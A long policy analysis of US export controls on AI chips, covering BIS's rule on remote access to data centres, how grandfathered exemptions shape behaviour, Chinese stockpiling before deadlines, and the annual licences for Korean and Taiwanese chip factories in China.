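A good model doesn't always require a leading cluster, however. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the basis for its later reasoning model R1, with about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which have the same processing power as H100s. A cluster of 758 chips could do that work in about five months. V3 dates from 2024 and is no longer among the leading models, but developers have since learned to get better results from the same amount of computing. BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them. A large language model can run on one or two eight-chip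 servers, so 758 chips could run dozens of copies at once for cyberattacks or weapons research.

The level of the threshold may matter less than what it measures. TPP measures how fast chips can compute, not how long they run. A customer that rents 5,000 H100s for a week far exceeds the threshold but uses only 840,000 chip-hours. One that rents 700 for a year stays below it but uses 6.1 million, enough to repeat DeepSeek's training run twice. A second limit on each customer's total chip-hours would catch the longer rental, and would also let officials allow short bursts of heavy use.

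The threshold also applies to data centres, although the risk comes from their customers. A Beijing developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of about 111 million TPP, without any operator exceeding the threshold. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model on all 7,000 chips, but would hardly matter for running thousands of separate copies of an existing model or generating text to train a new one in China. Only BIS could notice the total, and operators below the threshold have no licence application in which to report their rentals.

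The control is better at preventing large training runs than at limiting the total computing power that Chinese companies rent. Lowering the threshold to 100 H100s would do little to change this. A developer would have to rent from more providers, and BIS would receive many more licence applications from harmless businesses.

### The exception for recommendation systems

BIS views commercial recommender systems as less of a threat, and there is also a good practical case for exempting them. Chinese retailers and video apps have hundreds of millions of users outside China and need computing power near those users. Without the exception, BIS would have to judge a large volume of licence applications for systems that recommend products and videos.

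But the exception depends entirely on what the chips are doing, which can change within an hour. A company could rent 5,000 H100s for its video app and use them to train a language model at night, when fewer people are watching. The operator might see a change in the pattern of power use or network traffic, but would find it difficult to prove the cause. Many recommenders now use the same kind of neural network as language models, so training one looks increasingly like training the other.

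The Chinese companies with the most legitimate need for the exception are also among those most able to misuse it. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs one of the world's largest recommendation businesses and is a leading developer of language models. An operator could reduce the risk by keeping recommendation work on separate machines, running only software it has approved and preserving records for inspectors. If the operator relies only on a customer's signed statement, the exception could allow much more in practice than BIS intended.

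The exception is also hard to reconcile with BIS's list of dangers, which includes "weaponized disinformation", because a recommender determines who sees the propaganda that an advanced model can write. BIS may have meant only the writing, or it may have judged that chip licensing is a poor way to deal with the influence of social media. That judgement would be sensible, since a government worried about what an app shows its citizens can regulate the app directly.

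### Support, objections and a bill in Congress

BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS officials will still have to decide what counts as linked, indirect or a recommender under a text that other departments drafted.

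Supporters see the control as completing the existing ones. BIS calls it a "logical extension" of the requirement for chips sold to Chinese-headquartered companies. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as "an important step" against loopholes that China had used for years. Their argument is partly persuasive, because a ban on buying chips achieves little if the same company can rent them abroad.

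As of December, the industry had not yet formally responded, because BIS had put the rule into effect at once and invited comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster, which advises technology companies, expects major consequences for a broad set of industries and urges them to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Operators also have a commercial reason to object. A Chinese customer they turn away may rent from a Chinese cloud company that uses Huawei chips. The operator would then lose the revenue, and the United States would lose a chance to monitor or interrupt the work.

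The H200 policy strengthens that complaint. BIS approved the shipment of almost 880,000 chips to China in six months, and the United States cannot shut them off once they arrive. It is odd, then, to worry about the 759th H100 rented in Osaka, where a friendly government can inspect the building. The best reply is that the January policy allows only older chips, while rental can offer the newest. But § 744.24 applies the same 12 million TPP threshold to older and newer chips, whereas a control designed around that reply would have treated Blackwell chips more strictly than H200s.

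Congress has considered a more direct approach. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate a foreigner's remote access to a controlled item as it does an export. The House passed it in January 2026, and by March law firms were preparing clients for it, as in Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). It was not among the three chip measures in December's compromise defence bill, its most likely route into law that year.

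The act would give BIS firmer authority over existing chips, because officials would no longer have to describe a new customer as an in-country transfer. It could also reach data centres inside the United States. A chip delivered to Virginia has not been exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so § 744.24 could not apply to it. A Beijing developer that needs a licence to rent 800 H100s in Osaka may still be able to rent them without one from an American company in the United States.

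## What does exempting existing operations do to behaviour?

When BIS extended its controls to remote use in November 2026, it gave data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days to obtain a licence. Most new licence requirements affect companies that signed contracts, ordered equipment or put up buildings under the old rules. Exempting these companies, known as grandfathering, spares them the cost of changing their plans. It also gives companies that expect an exemption a reason to build or buy as much as possible before a rule takes effect, so that they qualify.

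### Forms of relief

A permanent exemption lets existing operations continue under the old terms indefinitely. A frozen exemption does the same, but only up to the capacity in place on a set date. A renewable licence requires the owner to reapply at the end of each term, as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC do for their factories in China. A grace period postpones the duty to comply. A temporary general licence leaves the rule in force but permits certain transactions for a limited time, so officials can attach conditions and choose who qualifies. A savings clause lets sellers complete shipments already under way.

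| Form of relief | Who gains | Cost to the control's purpose | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Existing owners, especially if the rule keeps out newcomers | The activity continues, and may grow | When the owner closes, or a later rule removes it |
| Frozen exemption | Existing owners, and customers with steady needs | The activity continues at its old size | When the equipment wears out, if replacements don't qualify |
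| Renewable licence | Existing owners, one term at a time | The activity continues while officials approve it | When officials refuse to renew |
| Grace period | Anyone who can act before the deadline | Normal activity until the deadline, plus any rush | On a fixed date, unless officials extend it |
| Temporary general licence | Companies whose transactions fit its terms | Only the permitted transactions continue | On its expiry date |
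| Savings clause | Sellers and buyers with goods in transit | Only those goods get through | On delivery |

A grace period for exports acts as a permanent exemption for chips that arrive before it ends, because the completed sales are not reversed. Rented compute can be exempted only temporarily, since the rental can stop when the period ends.

### Why relief weakens the reason to prepare

The usual economic case against relief comes from the Harvard legal economist Louis Kaplow. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), he argued that uncertainty about future law is much like any other business risk, and that markets generally deal with it more efficiently than government relief does. According to Adler's *Legal Transitions*, the article overturned the conventional wisdom of its time.

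Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, illustrates the argument with floods. If landowners expect the government to compensate them for flood damage, they build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits from dry years while the government bears part of their flood losses. A manufacturer whose product might turn out to be dangerous faces similar incentives. If it expects no relief, it invests less as a ban becomes more likely, which is desirable if the ban would be justified. Expecting an exemption removes this reason to invest less.

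Expecting an exemption for existing operations can lead operators to do more of what a restriction is meant to limit. Suppose an operator is considering a $100 million cluster for a Chinese customer and thinks there is an even chance of a new restriction. The cluster will earn $130 million without the restriction and $60 million with it. The average is $95 million, so the operator doesn't build. If the operator expects a full exemption, the cluster earns $130 million either way, so the operator builds it.

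Kaplow also compares forms of relief that are worth the same amount to the companies receiving them. If a product is harmful, paying its makers to stop does less damage than exempting them, because production ends. Delaying the rule for everyone does more damage than exempting only existing makers, because newcomers can use the delay too. Newcomers have the most reason to hurry if everything they build before the deadline stays exempt afterwards.

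Kaplow thinks it is often better to apply a slightly weaker rule at once than to delay the full rule. The last increases in strictness before the ideal level usually bring the smallest gains, so little is lost by omitting them. For chips, BIS could immediately set a threshold of 20 million TPP, then lower it to 12 million. The rule would cover the largest clusters, which are the most useful for training, from the start.

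### When past investment justifies leniency

Kaplow's colleague Steven Shavell took a more favourable view of exemptions in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008). He considers a factory that installed an approved smoke scrubber five years ago, before a better and cheaper one became available. A new factory should install the better scrubber, but the old factory would have to pay for a second scrubber and would gain only the difference in performance.

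In one of Shavell's numerical examples, a company already has a device that keeps the risk of an accident at 7%, and an accident would do $700,000 of harm. A new device that reduces the risk to 5% costs $20,000 but would prevent only $14,000 of expected harm (2% of $700,000), so the company should keep the old one. If an accident would instead do $900,000 of harm, the best device costs $22,000 and reduces the risk to 4%. Switching would then prevent $27,000 of expected harm (3% of $900,000), so it is worthwhile.

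Shavell then adjusts the comparison for the costs of switching, the upkeep of the old device and its resale value. Together, these adjustments mean that an exemption is justified if:

new device + cost of switching − upkeep saved − resale value > reduction in expected harm

The argument applies only to precautions that last. A company can inspect a tank for leaks more often next month, and its past inspections don't make that more expensive. Similarly, a data centre might need new staff and software to screen its customers more closely, but it would not have to scrap an earlier safety investment.

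An operator that took no precautions has an even weaker claim to an exemption. Applying the new rule to it brings the rule's full benefit instead of a small improvement, and Shavell finds that only the cost of switching can justify an exemption. Many data centre operators that rented chips to Chinese companies before November 2026 were in this position. They had invested in computing capacity, which other customers can use, and US rules had generally not required them to limit who used it. A chip factory has a better claim to leniency, because its owner can't easily move the building or find another use for it.

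Shavell replies to Kaplow that expected relief can't distort a decision the regulator has already made. If the law specifies which scrubber to install, a factory must install it whatever relief it expects. Shavell thinks Kaplow's objection applies more strongly where companies pay for the harm they cause and decide for themselves how to prevent it. But Shavell accepts that exemptions can affect decisions that regulators leave open, such as whether to enter an industry. Regulators also leave companies to decide how many uncontrolled chips to buy before a rule takes effect, so Kaplow's objection is a serious one for chip controls.

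### Why exempt plants stay open

Pollution rules that exempt existing equipment can lead companies to keep it longer. In Stavins's *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2005), a company replaces a machine once rising maintenance costs make replacement worthwhile. A rule that makes new machines more expensive but spares old ones postpones that point. Where new machines are cleaner, a stricter standard for them can therefore increase total pollution for a time. Stavins treats whether this happens in a given industry as an empirical question.

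The US Clean Air Act of 1970 exempted existing power plants from the standards for new ones. Flatt and Connolly write in *'Grandfathered' Air Pollution Sources and Pollution Control* that the exemption was expected to be temporary. Yet Shavell found that many of the plants were still operating almost four decades later and produced most of the power industry's air pollution. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006) point out in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* that the owner of an exempt plant may also use it more.

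Owners can prolong an exemption by rebuilding a plant piece by piece. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that owners have more incentive to keep old plants open if they can modernise them without meeting the new standards. US regulators tried to distinguish routine maintenance from major modifications, which could end the exemption. According to Flatt and Connolly, some companies deliberately evaded this distinction. Shavell objects to the distinction because a modification that leaves pollution unchanged may be the cheapest opportunity to install cleaner equipment. He would limit how long power plants stay exempt, or make owners justify an extension.

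Exempt owners can end up better off than before the rule. Kaplow notes that a ban on new producers protects existing ones from competition, and Stavins sees this as one reason established companies support strict standards for newcomers. If only a few data centre owners could rent large numbers of chips to Chinese companies without a licence, they could charge more. They would have good reason to lobby for a strict rule with a generous exemption.

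### How chips differ from power plants

New power plants are usually cleaner than old ones, so society loses when an owner delays replacing an old plant. BIS, however, worries most about the newest chips. If an exemption leads an operator to keep renting out H100s instead of replacing them with GB300s, that serves the purpose of the control. Delayed replacement, the main harm in Stavins's account, is therefore largely not a problem for chips, although the rush to qualify for the exemption and the protection from competition remain.

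Chips also become outdated much faster. Stavins finds that exemptions cause the most trouble where equipment wears out and becomes outdated slowly, as with power plants and buildings. The GB300 followed the H100 by about three years and has nearly four times its TPP. An exemption covering only chips already installed therefore loses much of its value within a few years, even if officials do nothing further.

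But when an exemption ends, the developer keeps any model it trained during that time. By contrast, when a power plant closes, the sulphur dioxide it has emitted leaves the air within weeks, though its carbon dioxide remains much longer. Even a short grace period can therefore do lasting damage if it covers a large cluster, although a long exemption for old equipment is less harmful for chips than for power plants.

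### A worked example

In an invented example, an operator has 10,000 H100s and adds 2,000 a month, all for one Chinese customer. The government announces that it will restrict such rentals but exempt chips installed before a cut-off six months away. The operator will have 22,000 exempt chips at the cut-off if it continues at its usual pace, or 34,000 if it doubles its monthly purchases.

Suppose that the customer needs 22,000 chips at the cut-off and that its needs triple every year.

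| Years after cut-off | Chips needed | Share met by 22,000 | Share met by 34,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66,000 | 33% | 52% |
| 2 | 198,000 | 11% | 17% |
| 3 | 594,000 | 4% | 6% |

After two years, the frozen stock of 22,000 chips meets one ninth of the customer's needs. At this rate of growth, the extra 12,000 chips bought in the rush delay the shortage by less than five months.

The effect of a frozen exemption depends on how fast the customer's needs grow. If they grow by only 20% a year, 22,000 chips still meet about 69% of them after two years, and the exemption works almost like a permanent one. This may suit the government well, because a company with a stable business, such as a carmaker running a voice assistant, could continue much as before, while a developer trying to train ever larger models would soon have too few chips.

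The cut-off date for the exemption makes a large difference to what the customer can do in the first year and much less to its position after that. At 40% of their rated 16-bit speed, 22,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 133 days, enough to reach the threshold above which BIS wanted to control model weights in 2025. If the government had exempted only chips installed on the day of the announcement, the 10,000 chips left to the customer would have needed about 290 days.

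The wording of a frozen exemption matters as much as its date. If the exemption capped the number of chips, the operator could replace its 22,000 H100s with 22,000 GB300s, equivalent to about 83,000 H100s, and meet 42% of the customer's needs after two years. Capping total TPP instead would prevent this. The government would also have to decide whether to exempt the site or the service. If the Chinese customer had been using only half the chips, an operator with an exempt site could move its other customers to another building and give the Chinese customer the whole cluster. An exemption limited to the computing power each customer was already using would be harder to exploit.

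### Buying before the deadline

Chinese companies have repeatedly placed large orders for chips when they had reason to expect tighter rules. Their incentive was similar to the one an exemption would create, because US sales restrictions have let companies keep chips already in China. However, these purchases are not direct evidence of how data centre operators would respond to an exemption.

In August 2023, Inquirer Technology's *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips to power AI* relayed a Financial Times report that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had placed orders that included about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year. On 17 October, BIS announced controls on the A800 and H800, which companies expected to take effect 30 days later.

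*Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) reports that Nvidia had completed its Chinese orders for 2023 and was pushing to deliver some of those for 2024 before the deadline. But on 24 October Nvidia disclosed that the government had applied the restrictions to its chips immediately, which put Chinese orders for 2024 worth more than $5 billion at risk. The two $5 billion figures may include some of the same orders, so adding them would exaggerate the rush.

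Orders for the H20 in early 2025 were larger. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reports that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of the year, ahead of a possible ban. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* puts the three companies' rush orders at more than $12 billion. They asked for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. The new licence requirement interrupted deliveries in April, after chips worth several billion dollars had shipped.

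A million H20s have about the same combined TPP as 150,000 H100s, though TPP understates how useful H20s are for running models. If Nvidia had delivered all million, the buyers would have had time to adapt to the restriction before they ran short of chips.

Companies had another reason to buy besides fear of a ban. The Standard's *Chinese firms place US$16 billion in order for new Nvidia chips* notes that Reuters had linked the increase in H20 orders to demand for DeepSeek's low-cost models. That demand could explain why companies wanted more chips, but it doesn't explain well why they asked for a year's supply within months. KrASIA reports that the three buyers had begun preparing for restrictions in 2024. Stockpiling probably accounts for much of the timing, though nobody can say how much of the $16 billion the companies would have spent anyway.

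Chinese companies also bought components early. Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory by August 2024 in anticipation of US restrictions, according to a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah (2024). They had increased their purchases since early that year, and China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half. BIS restricted sales of the memory to China that December, so the buyers had most of a year to build up stocks before it announced the rule.

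Ending grace periods would therefore stop only part of the rush. The government cut short Nvidia's early deliveries by acting immediately in October 2023, and the sudden H20 requirement left buyers with fewer chips than they had requested. But the H20 buyers had been responding to rumours and past experience, and there was no announced deadline to bring forward. Setting the cut-off date for a data-centre exemption before the announcement would remove the reward for a last-minute rush, but it would not discourage companies from building early if they had learned that each new rule spared whatever already existed.

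### The case for relief

Operators argue that they borrowed money and signed contracts in reliance on the law as it stood, so it seems unfair to change the rules halfway through. Kaplow considers this argument circular, because companies are entitled to expect protection only if the government has a policy of giving it. The argument is also weaker where change was easy to foresee. By the time BIS restricted remote access in November 2026, the House had already passed a bill on the subject, and chip rules had changed almost every year since 2022.

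Exempting existing companies for the sake of fairness can also be unfair to new ones, which have to compete under stricter terms, as Stavins observes. Fairness can justify giving an operator enough time to find new customers or renegotiate a loan, but Nash and Revesz conclude that it can't justify exemptions without significant limits.

Kaplow's argument for private insurance is less convincing for small operators. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, argues that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable, because a new law causes losses for many policyholders at once. He concludes that governments should generally soften such changes. Kaplow answers that large companies with many shareholders can bear the risk without insurance. That is true of Nvidia, but not of a local data-centre company with heavy debts and one large customer.

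Kaplow's basic argument also assumes that the new rule is a good one, but the United States has abandoned or reversed several chip rules soon after issuing them. Companies that put off preparing for the AI Diffusion Rule saved money when the government dropped it. The government restricted the H20 too suddenly for Nvidia to wait, then reversed the restriction within months.

Allied governments want exemptions that protect their companies. The United States depends on these governments to inspect sites and investigate buyers in their territory, and they are less likely to help if a new rule suddenly damages their companies. A somewhat weaker rule that allies help to enforce may restrict China more than a strict one they resist. But if the United States exempts one ally to win its support, it will find it hard to refuse the next, and each exemption gives Chinese buyers another place to look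 for chips.

A sudden rule can also harm the country that issues it. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, for "any future export" to China or Russia of A100s, H100s or systems containing them (quoted in WorldECR, *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China*, 2022). Nvidia warned that the restriction could interfere with development of the H100, because some of that work depended on exports to China (The National, 2022).

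The government responded within a week. On 1 September Nvidia announced that it could continue the exports needed to develop the H100. According to the filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million, Prevent Completion of H100*, Nvidia could also make the exports needed to support American users of the A100 until 1 March 2023, and could fill and ship orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023.

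These permissions gave Nvidia six months to a year to rearrange its operations. They did little for Chinese buyers, who still needed licences, and BNN Bloomberg (2022) noted that the filing mentioned no licence for them. Investors were not reassured, because Nvidia could still lose the $400 million in quarterly sales it had said were at risk. The government had protected its own supply chain without giving the restricted customers more time to stockpile, which is much harder to do when the existing operation is a foreign-owned factory inside China.

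## What happened to the foreign-owned chip factories in China?

In October 2022, along with its first controls on AI chips, BIS restricted the equipment that factories in China need to make advanced chips. The restrictions also applied to plants there owned by South Korean and Taiwanese companies. Samsung makes NAND flash memory, which stores data in phones and solid-state drives, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and servers, in Wuxi, and NAND in Dalian. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, makes older kinds of chips in Nanjing. The plants have kept running, at first on one-year waivers, then with open-ended validated end user (VEU) status and, since January 2026, on annual licences.

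### From waivers to annual licences

The 2022 controls covered factories that made NAND with at least 128 layers of memory cells, DRAM of the 18-nanometre generation or better, or processors of roughly the 16-nanometre generation or better. BIS said it would presumptively deny licence applications for Chinese-owned plants that met these thresholds and review those for foreign-owned plants case by case. Case-by-case review could still have disrupted production, because a chip factory constantly receives parts and machines from many suppliers. BIS relented within days. The Korea Times (2022) reports that SK Hynix received a one-year exemption by letter, and Caixin's *Global Chipmakers Win Waiver to Use Lower-Tech U.S. Products in Chinese Factories* (2022) reports that Intel, Samsung and TSMC also got one-year waivers.

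In October 2023 BIS gave the two Korean companies much broader terms under the VEU programme. Its notice in the Federal Register (2023) let the Xi'an plant receive almost anything it needed to make NAND, except equipment for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. Wuxi got the same terms for DRAM. The notice set no end date, but BIS's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) lists conditions for VEU status: civil use only, US approval of customers, technology protection plans and regular reporting. TSMC's Nanjing plant did not get VEU status until 2024, according to TrendForce's *US to End TSMC Nanjing Waiver by End-2025* (2025).

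The Trump administration called this arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and announced its end on 29 August 2025. Four days later BIS published the rule, *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), which took effect on 31 December. It removed the Xi'an and Wuxi plants from the VEU list, along with the Dalian plant, which was still listed under its former owner, Intel. Fortune (2025) reports that TSMC received a separate notice with the same end date.

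BIS approved licences for Samsung and SK Hynix for 2026 one day before the old status expired, according to Tom's Hardware, and TSMC also got one. According to 권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]*, the Korean companies had not received licences for 2027 by 9 December 2026. Because BIS acted so late the year before, the delay is only weak evidence that it intends to refuse.

### How much memory is at stake?

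The Korean companies depend on their Chinese plants far more than TSMC does. The memory figures below are analysts' estimates from around 2023, and the shares may have changed since.

| Plant | Owner | Product | Share of owner's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | about 40% of its NAND |
| Wuxi | SK Hynix | DRAM | about 40% of its DRAM |
| Dalian | SK Hynix | NAND | about 20% of its NAND |
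| Nanjing | TSMC | 16 nm and 28 nm chips | about 3% of its capacity |

The Nanjing figure comes from Taiwan's economics ministry, as reported by TrendForce. The plant can process about 60,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips) a month, two thirds of them for older 28-nanometre chips. Many of its chips go into cars.

If SK Hynix makes about 30% of the world's DRAM, its Wuxi plant alone makes about 12% of the world's supply. Similarly, if Samsung has 30% of the NAND market and SK Hynix has 20%, the Xi'an and Dalian plants together make about 16% of the world's NAND. These figures are rough, but losing either amount would matter a great deal because buyers can't easily do without memory and new factories take years to build. When a fire damaged the Wuxi plant in September 2013, DRAM spot prices rose by about a fifth within days.

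A plant that lost its licence would keep running until parts wore out or machines needed a supplier's engineers, and output would fall over weeks or months as one process after another failed. Customers would have some time to look for other suppliers, though in late 2026 they would have struggled to find them. Edaily's *前 美상무부 관리 "삼성·SK 中공장, 1년 허가에 구형 공장 전락 우려* (2026) describes a worldwide memory shortage. The NAND market was softer than that suggests, and China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026) reports that both Korean companies were preparing for lower NAND prices. A stoppage at Wuxi would therefore probably have done more damage than one at Dalian.

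### When does maintenance become an upgrade?

BIS said in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that it intended to grant licences for former VEU plants to keep operating, but not "to expand capacity or upgrade technology". The announcement did not define either term, and expansion and upgrades are hard to separate from ordinary work in a memory factory.

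Suppose a plant that processes 100,000 wafers a month converts its lines from 128-layer to 236-layer NAND. Each wafer now stores about 84% more data but takes longer to process, so the plant can make only 80,000 a month. The plant produces 48% more storage in total, but an official who counted wafers would see a 20% drop and conclude that it had shrunk.

Replacement parts raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If an etching machine from 2014 breaks and its maker no longer sells that model, the replacement will probably be faster or more precise. If it is faster and etching was the slowest step, the whole plant speeds up. Output can also rise without new equipment. A plant that raises its yield, the share of its chips that work, from 85% to 90% has about 6% more chips to sell. BIS could hold output constant only by forbidding engineers to make such improvements.

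SK Hynix wants to install American equipment in Mod B, a part of the Dalian plant. The company regards this as filling an existing empty cleanroom, while Washington sees a possible expansion or upgrade, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*. Washington has the better argument, because BIS's policy concerns capacity, and equipping an empty cleanroom adds capacity even if the building already exists. The Commerce Department has put the application on hold without formally refusing it, according to 이 (2026), in *美 상무부, SK하이닉스 中 다롄 공장 증설용 장비 허가 보류…뉴욕 투자에도 영향*.

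The ban on upgrading existing production lines looks less absolute in practice than it did in the announcement. Nam reports that the 2026 licences exclude equipment for upgrading technology. Yet Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026) reports that in October 2026 both companies were modernising their Chinese plants to make more advanced memory, and that Samsung told Reuters it was doing so in close coordination with Washington. BIS may have accepted some improvements as part of normal operation, or the companies may have used equipment that they had imported before 2026 or that US rules don't cover.

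A strictly enforced ban would slowly close the plants. Memory makers compete mainly on cost per bit, which they lower by upgrading, and a semiconductor expert interviewed by 권 says plants with such large output need to upgrade continually. A former senior Commerce Department official quoted by Edaily expects annual licences to gradually push the plants into making older products. The annual licences are thus close to a frozen exemption.

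BIS could make the line clearer by setting a ceiling for each plant, for example on NAND layers and wafers per month, and allowing exports of all parts and machines to plants that stay below it. The companies already keep records of both. A fixed ceiling would make the plants obsolete within several years, but one that rose to stay a generation or two behind the factories in South Korea would keep them in business. BIS planned something similar for data centres with its national VEU limits under the AI Diffusion Rule.

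### What the annual licences changed

Revoking the plants' VEU status created less paperwork than BIS had expected. BIS had forecast 1,000 extra licence applications a year. By its estimates, these would have taken exporters 495 hours to fill in, and officials would have had to review each one. BIS avoided most of this work by creating a new "Fab License". According to BIS (2026), the factory holds the licence and gives its number to suppliers, who ship under it. Deccan Chronicle's *US Grants TSMC Annual Licence To Import US Chipmaking Tools into China* reports that TSMC said its suppliers therefore needed no licences of their own.

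| | VEU status for the Korean plants | Annual licence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate licence for each supplier? | No | No |
| Main equipment excluded | EUV | EUV |
| Expansion and upgrades | Allowed for the plant's type of memory | Against BIS's stated policy |
| Quantity limits | None in the notice | Yes |
| Expiry | No date | After a year |
| If BIS does nothing | Shipments continue | Shipments stop |

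The last row matters most. To stop shipments to a VEU, BIS used to have to remove the plant from a published list, and in this case it gave 120 days' notice. Now it can stop them without explanation by not answering an application, which leaves the company no decision to challenge. This happened to SK Hynix with Mod B.

The short term also makes planning difficult. Chipmakers often order machines a year or more before delivery, so in December 2026 Samsung could have had equipment on order for the following spring without knowing whether the supplier could ship it. It could still buy spare parts in advance, but starting a three-year conversion of a production line would be a large risk.

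Even so, Samsung and SK Hynix were raising their equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*. They may have been hurrying to install what they could while they still had permission, much as Chinese companies hurried to buy H20s. But analysts interviewed by Reuters cited competition and demand from AI, which would have encouraged the same spending under VEU status.

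### Was BIS right to end VEU status?

BIS's main public argument was that the privilege was unfair because no US-owned factory in China had it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, objected to loopholes that "put U.S. companies at a competitive disadvantage". But by 2025 no American company ran a comparable memory factory in China, which weakens the comparison. Intel had owned the Dalian plant and received a waiver for it in 2022, but it had since sold the plant to SK Hynix. Micron, the American memory maker, competes with both Korean companies worldwide and would gain if their costs rose, while American equipment makers would lose sales.

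Annual licences also give Washington something to bargain with, but the Dalian dispute shows how hard this is to use well. Solidigm, an American subsidiary of SK Hynix, planned to spend $45 billion on two NAND factories in New York State, partly with revenue from a larger Dalian plant. It made the project conditional on US approval for the Dalian equipment. The approval didn't come, and Solidigm gave up the site in early December 2026. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who blame US controls for cutting off the money for factories that Washington wants.

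They have a point, but the licence was not the only problem. China Money Network reports that a slowdown in the NAND market contributed to the decision, and a county official in New York mentioned a federal tax credit that was about to expire. Their point also doesn't show that BIS should have agreed. Approving the expansion in return for the New York factories would have shown every other company with a plant in China what it would take to get an exemption. The administration had been willing to consider investment alongside security in the Gulf, but it had so far refused to let investment decide the Dalian case.

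The argument about technology leakage is stronger for people than for machines. Engineers who learn to run an advanced production line in Xi'an can take that knowledge to a Chinese competitor. In 2023 South Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive with stealing plans in order to build a copy of a Samsung factory less than two kilometres from the Xi'an plant. A licence requirement for equipment would not have prevented that, though engineers learn less at a plant that never upgrades. Technology now also flows the other way. *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) describes reported deals under which the Korean companies license patents from the Chinese memory maker YMTC. The patents cover a way of bonding wafers together to make NAND, so China has less to steal in this area.

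Critics of the revocation worry most about YMTC and CXMT, China's leading makers of NAND and DRAM, because Chinese customers may buy from them if Korean-owned plants in China fall behind. Beijing is also promoting Chinese equipment makers, and DIGITIMES reports that it requires companies to use domestic machines for at least half of any new capacity. If YMTC and CXMT can still expand by buying foreign equipment, a freeze on the Korean plants shifts customers to them and does little for American security. If they can't expand, the freeze mainly makes memory scarcer. Either way, the freeze is hard to justify unless leakage from the Korean plants is a serious problem, and BIS has published no evidence that it is.

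Samsung and SK Hynix could try to sell their assets in China, but the expert interviewed by 권 doubts they would get a fair price under these restrictions. The most likely buyers are Chinese, and a sale would give them trained staff and a working factory. That seems unlikely to serve the purpose of the controls.

### Servicing and the Match Act

Controls on new equipment let Chinese-owned plants keep the machines they have already bought. But chipmaking machines need frequent adjustment, spare parts and software updates, often from the manufacturer's own engineers, so a government can weaken a factory by forbidding this servicing. Such a ban is the opposite of an exemption for existing operations, because it makes equipment the factory already owns less useful.

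Since 2022, the United States has barred Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking at Chinese-owned plants without a licence. The 2023 validated end-user (VEU) notice lifted parts of that restriction for Xi'an and Wuxi. But the restriction applies to Americans, and most of ASML's engineers are not American. ASML may not sell or service extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines in China, according to DIGITIMES. This costs it little, because it has never delivered one to the mainland. But Chinese factories have many of its deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which are a generation older. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made fairly advanced chips without EUV by passing the same wafer through DUV machines several times.

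Some members of Congress want to restrict this servicing as well as new sales, and their effort produced the Match Act. 권 reports that the act would raise the equipment controls of allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to the American level, and that it covers ASML's DUV immersion machines and some tools that bond chips together. The Dutch government has preferred to make its own decisions. It has required licences for the more advanced immersion machines since 2023 and took over licensing of two older models from the United States in 2024. China provided more than a third of ASML's revenue that year, so the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of a rule that Congress wrote.

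A servicing ban would work faster than a ban on sales, and Chinese companies could not avoid it by stockpiling machines, although they could stockpile spare parts and train their own technicians. ASML's engineers would also no longer see how customers used the machines, which Western governments may want to know. A buyer in any country might hesitate to order a machine costing tens of millions of dollars if a foreign government could later cut off its maintenance.

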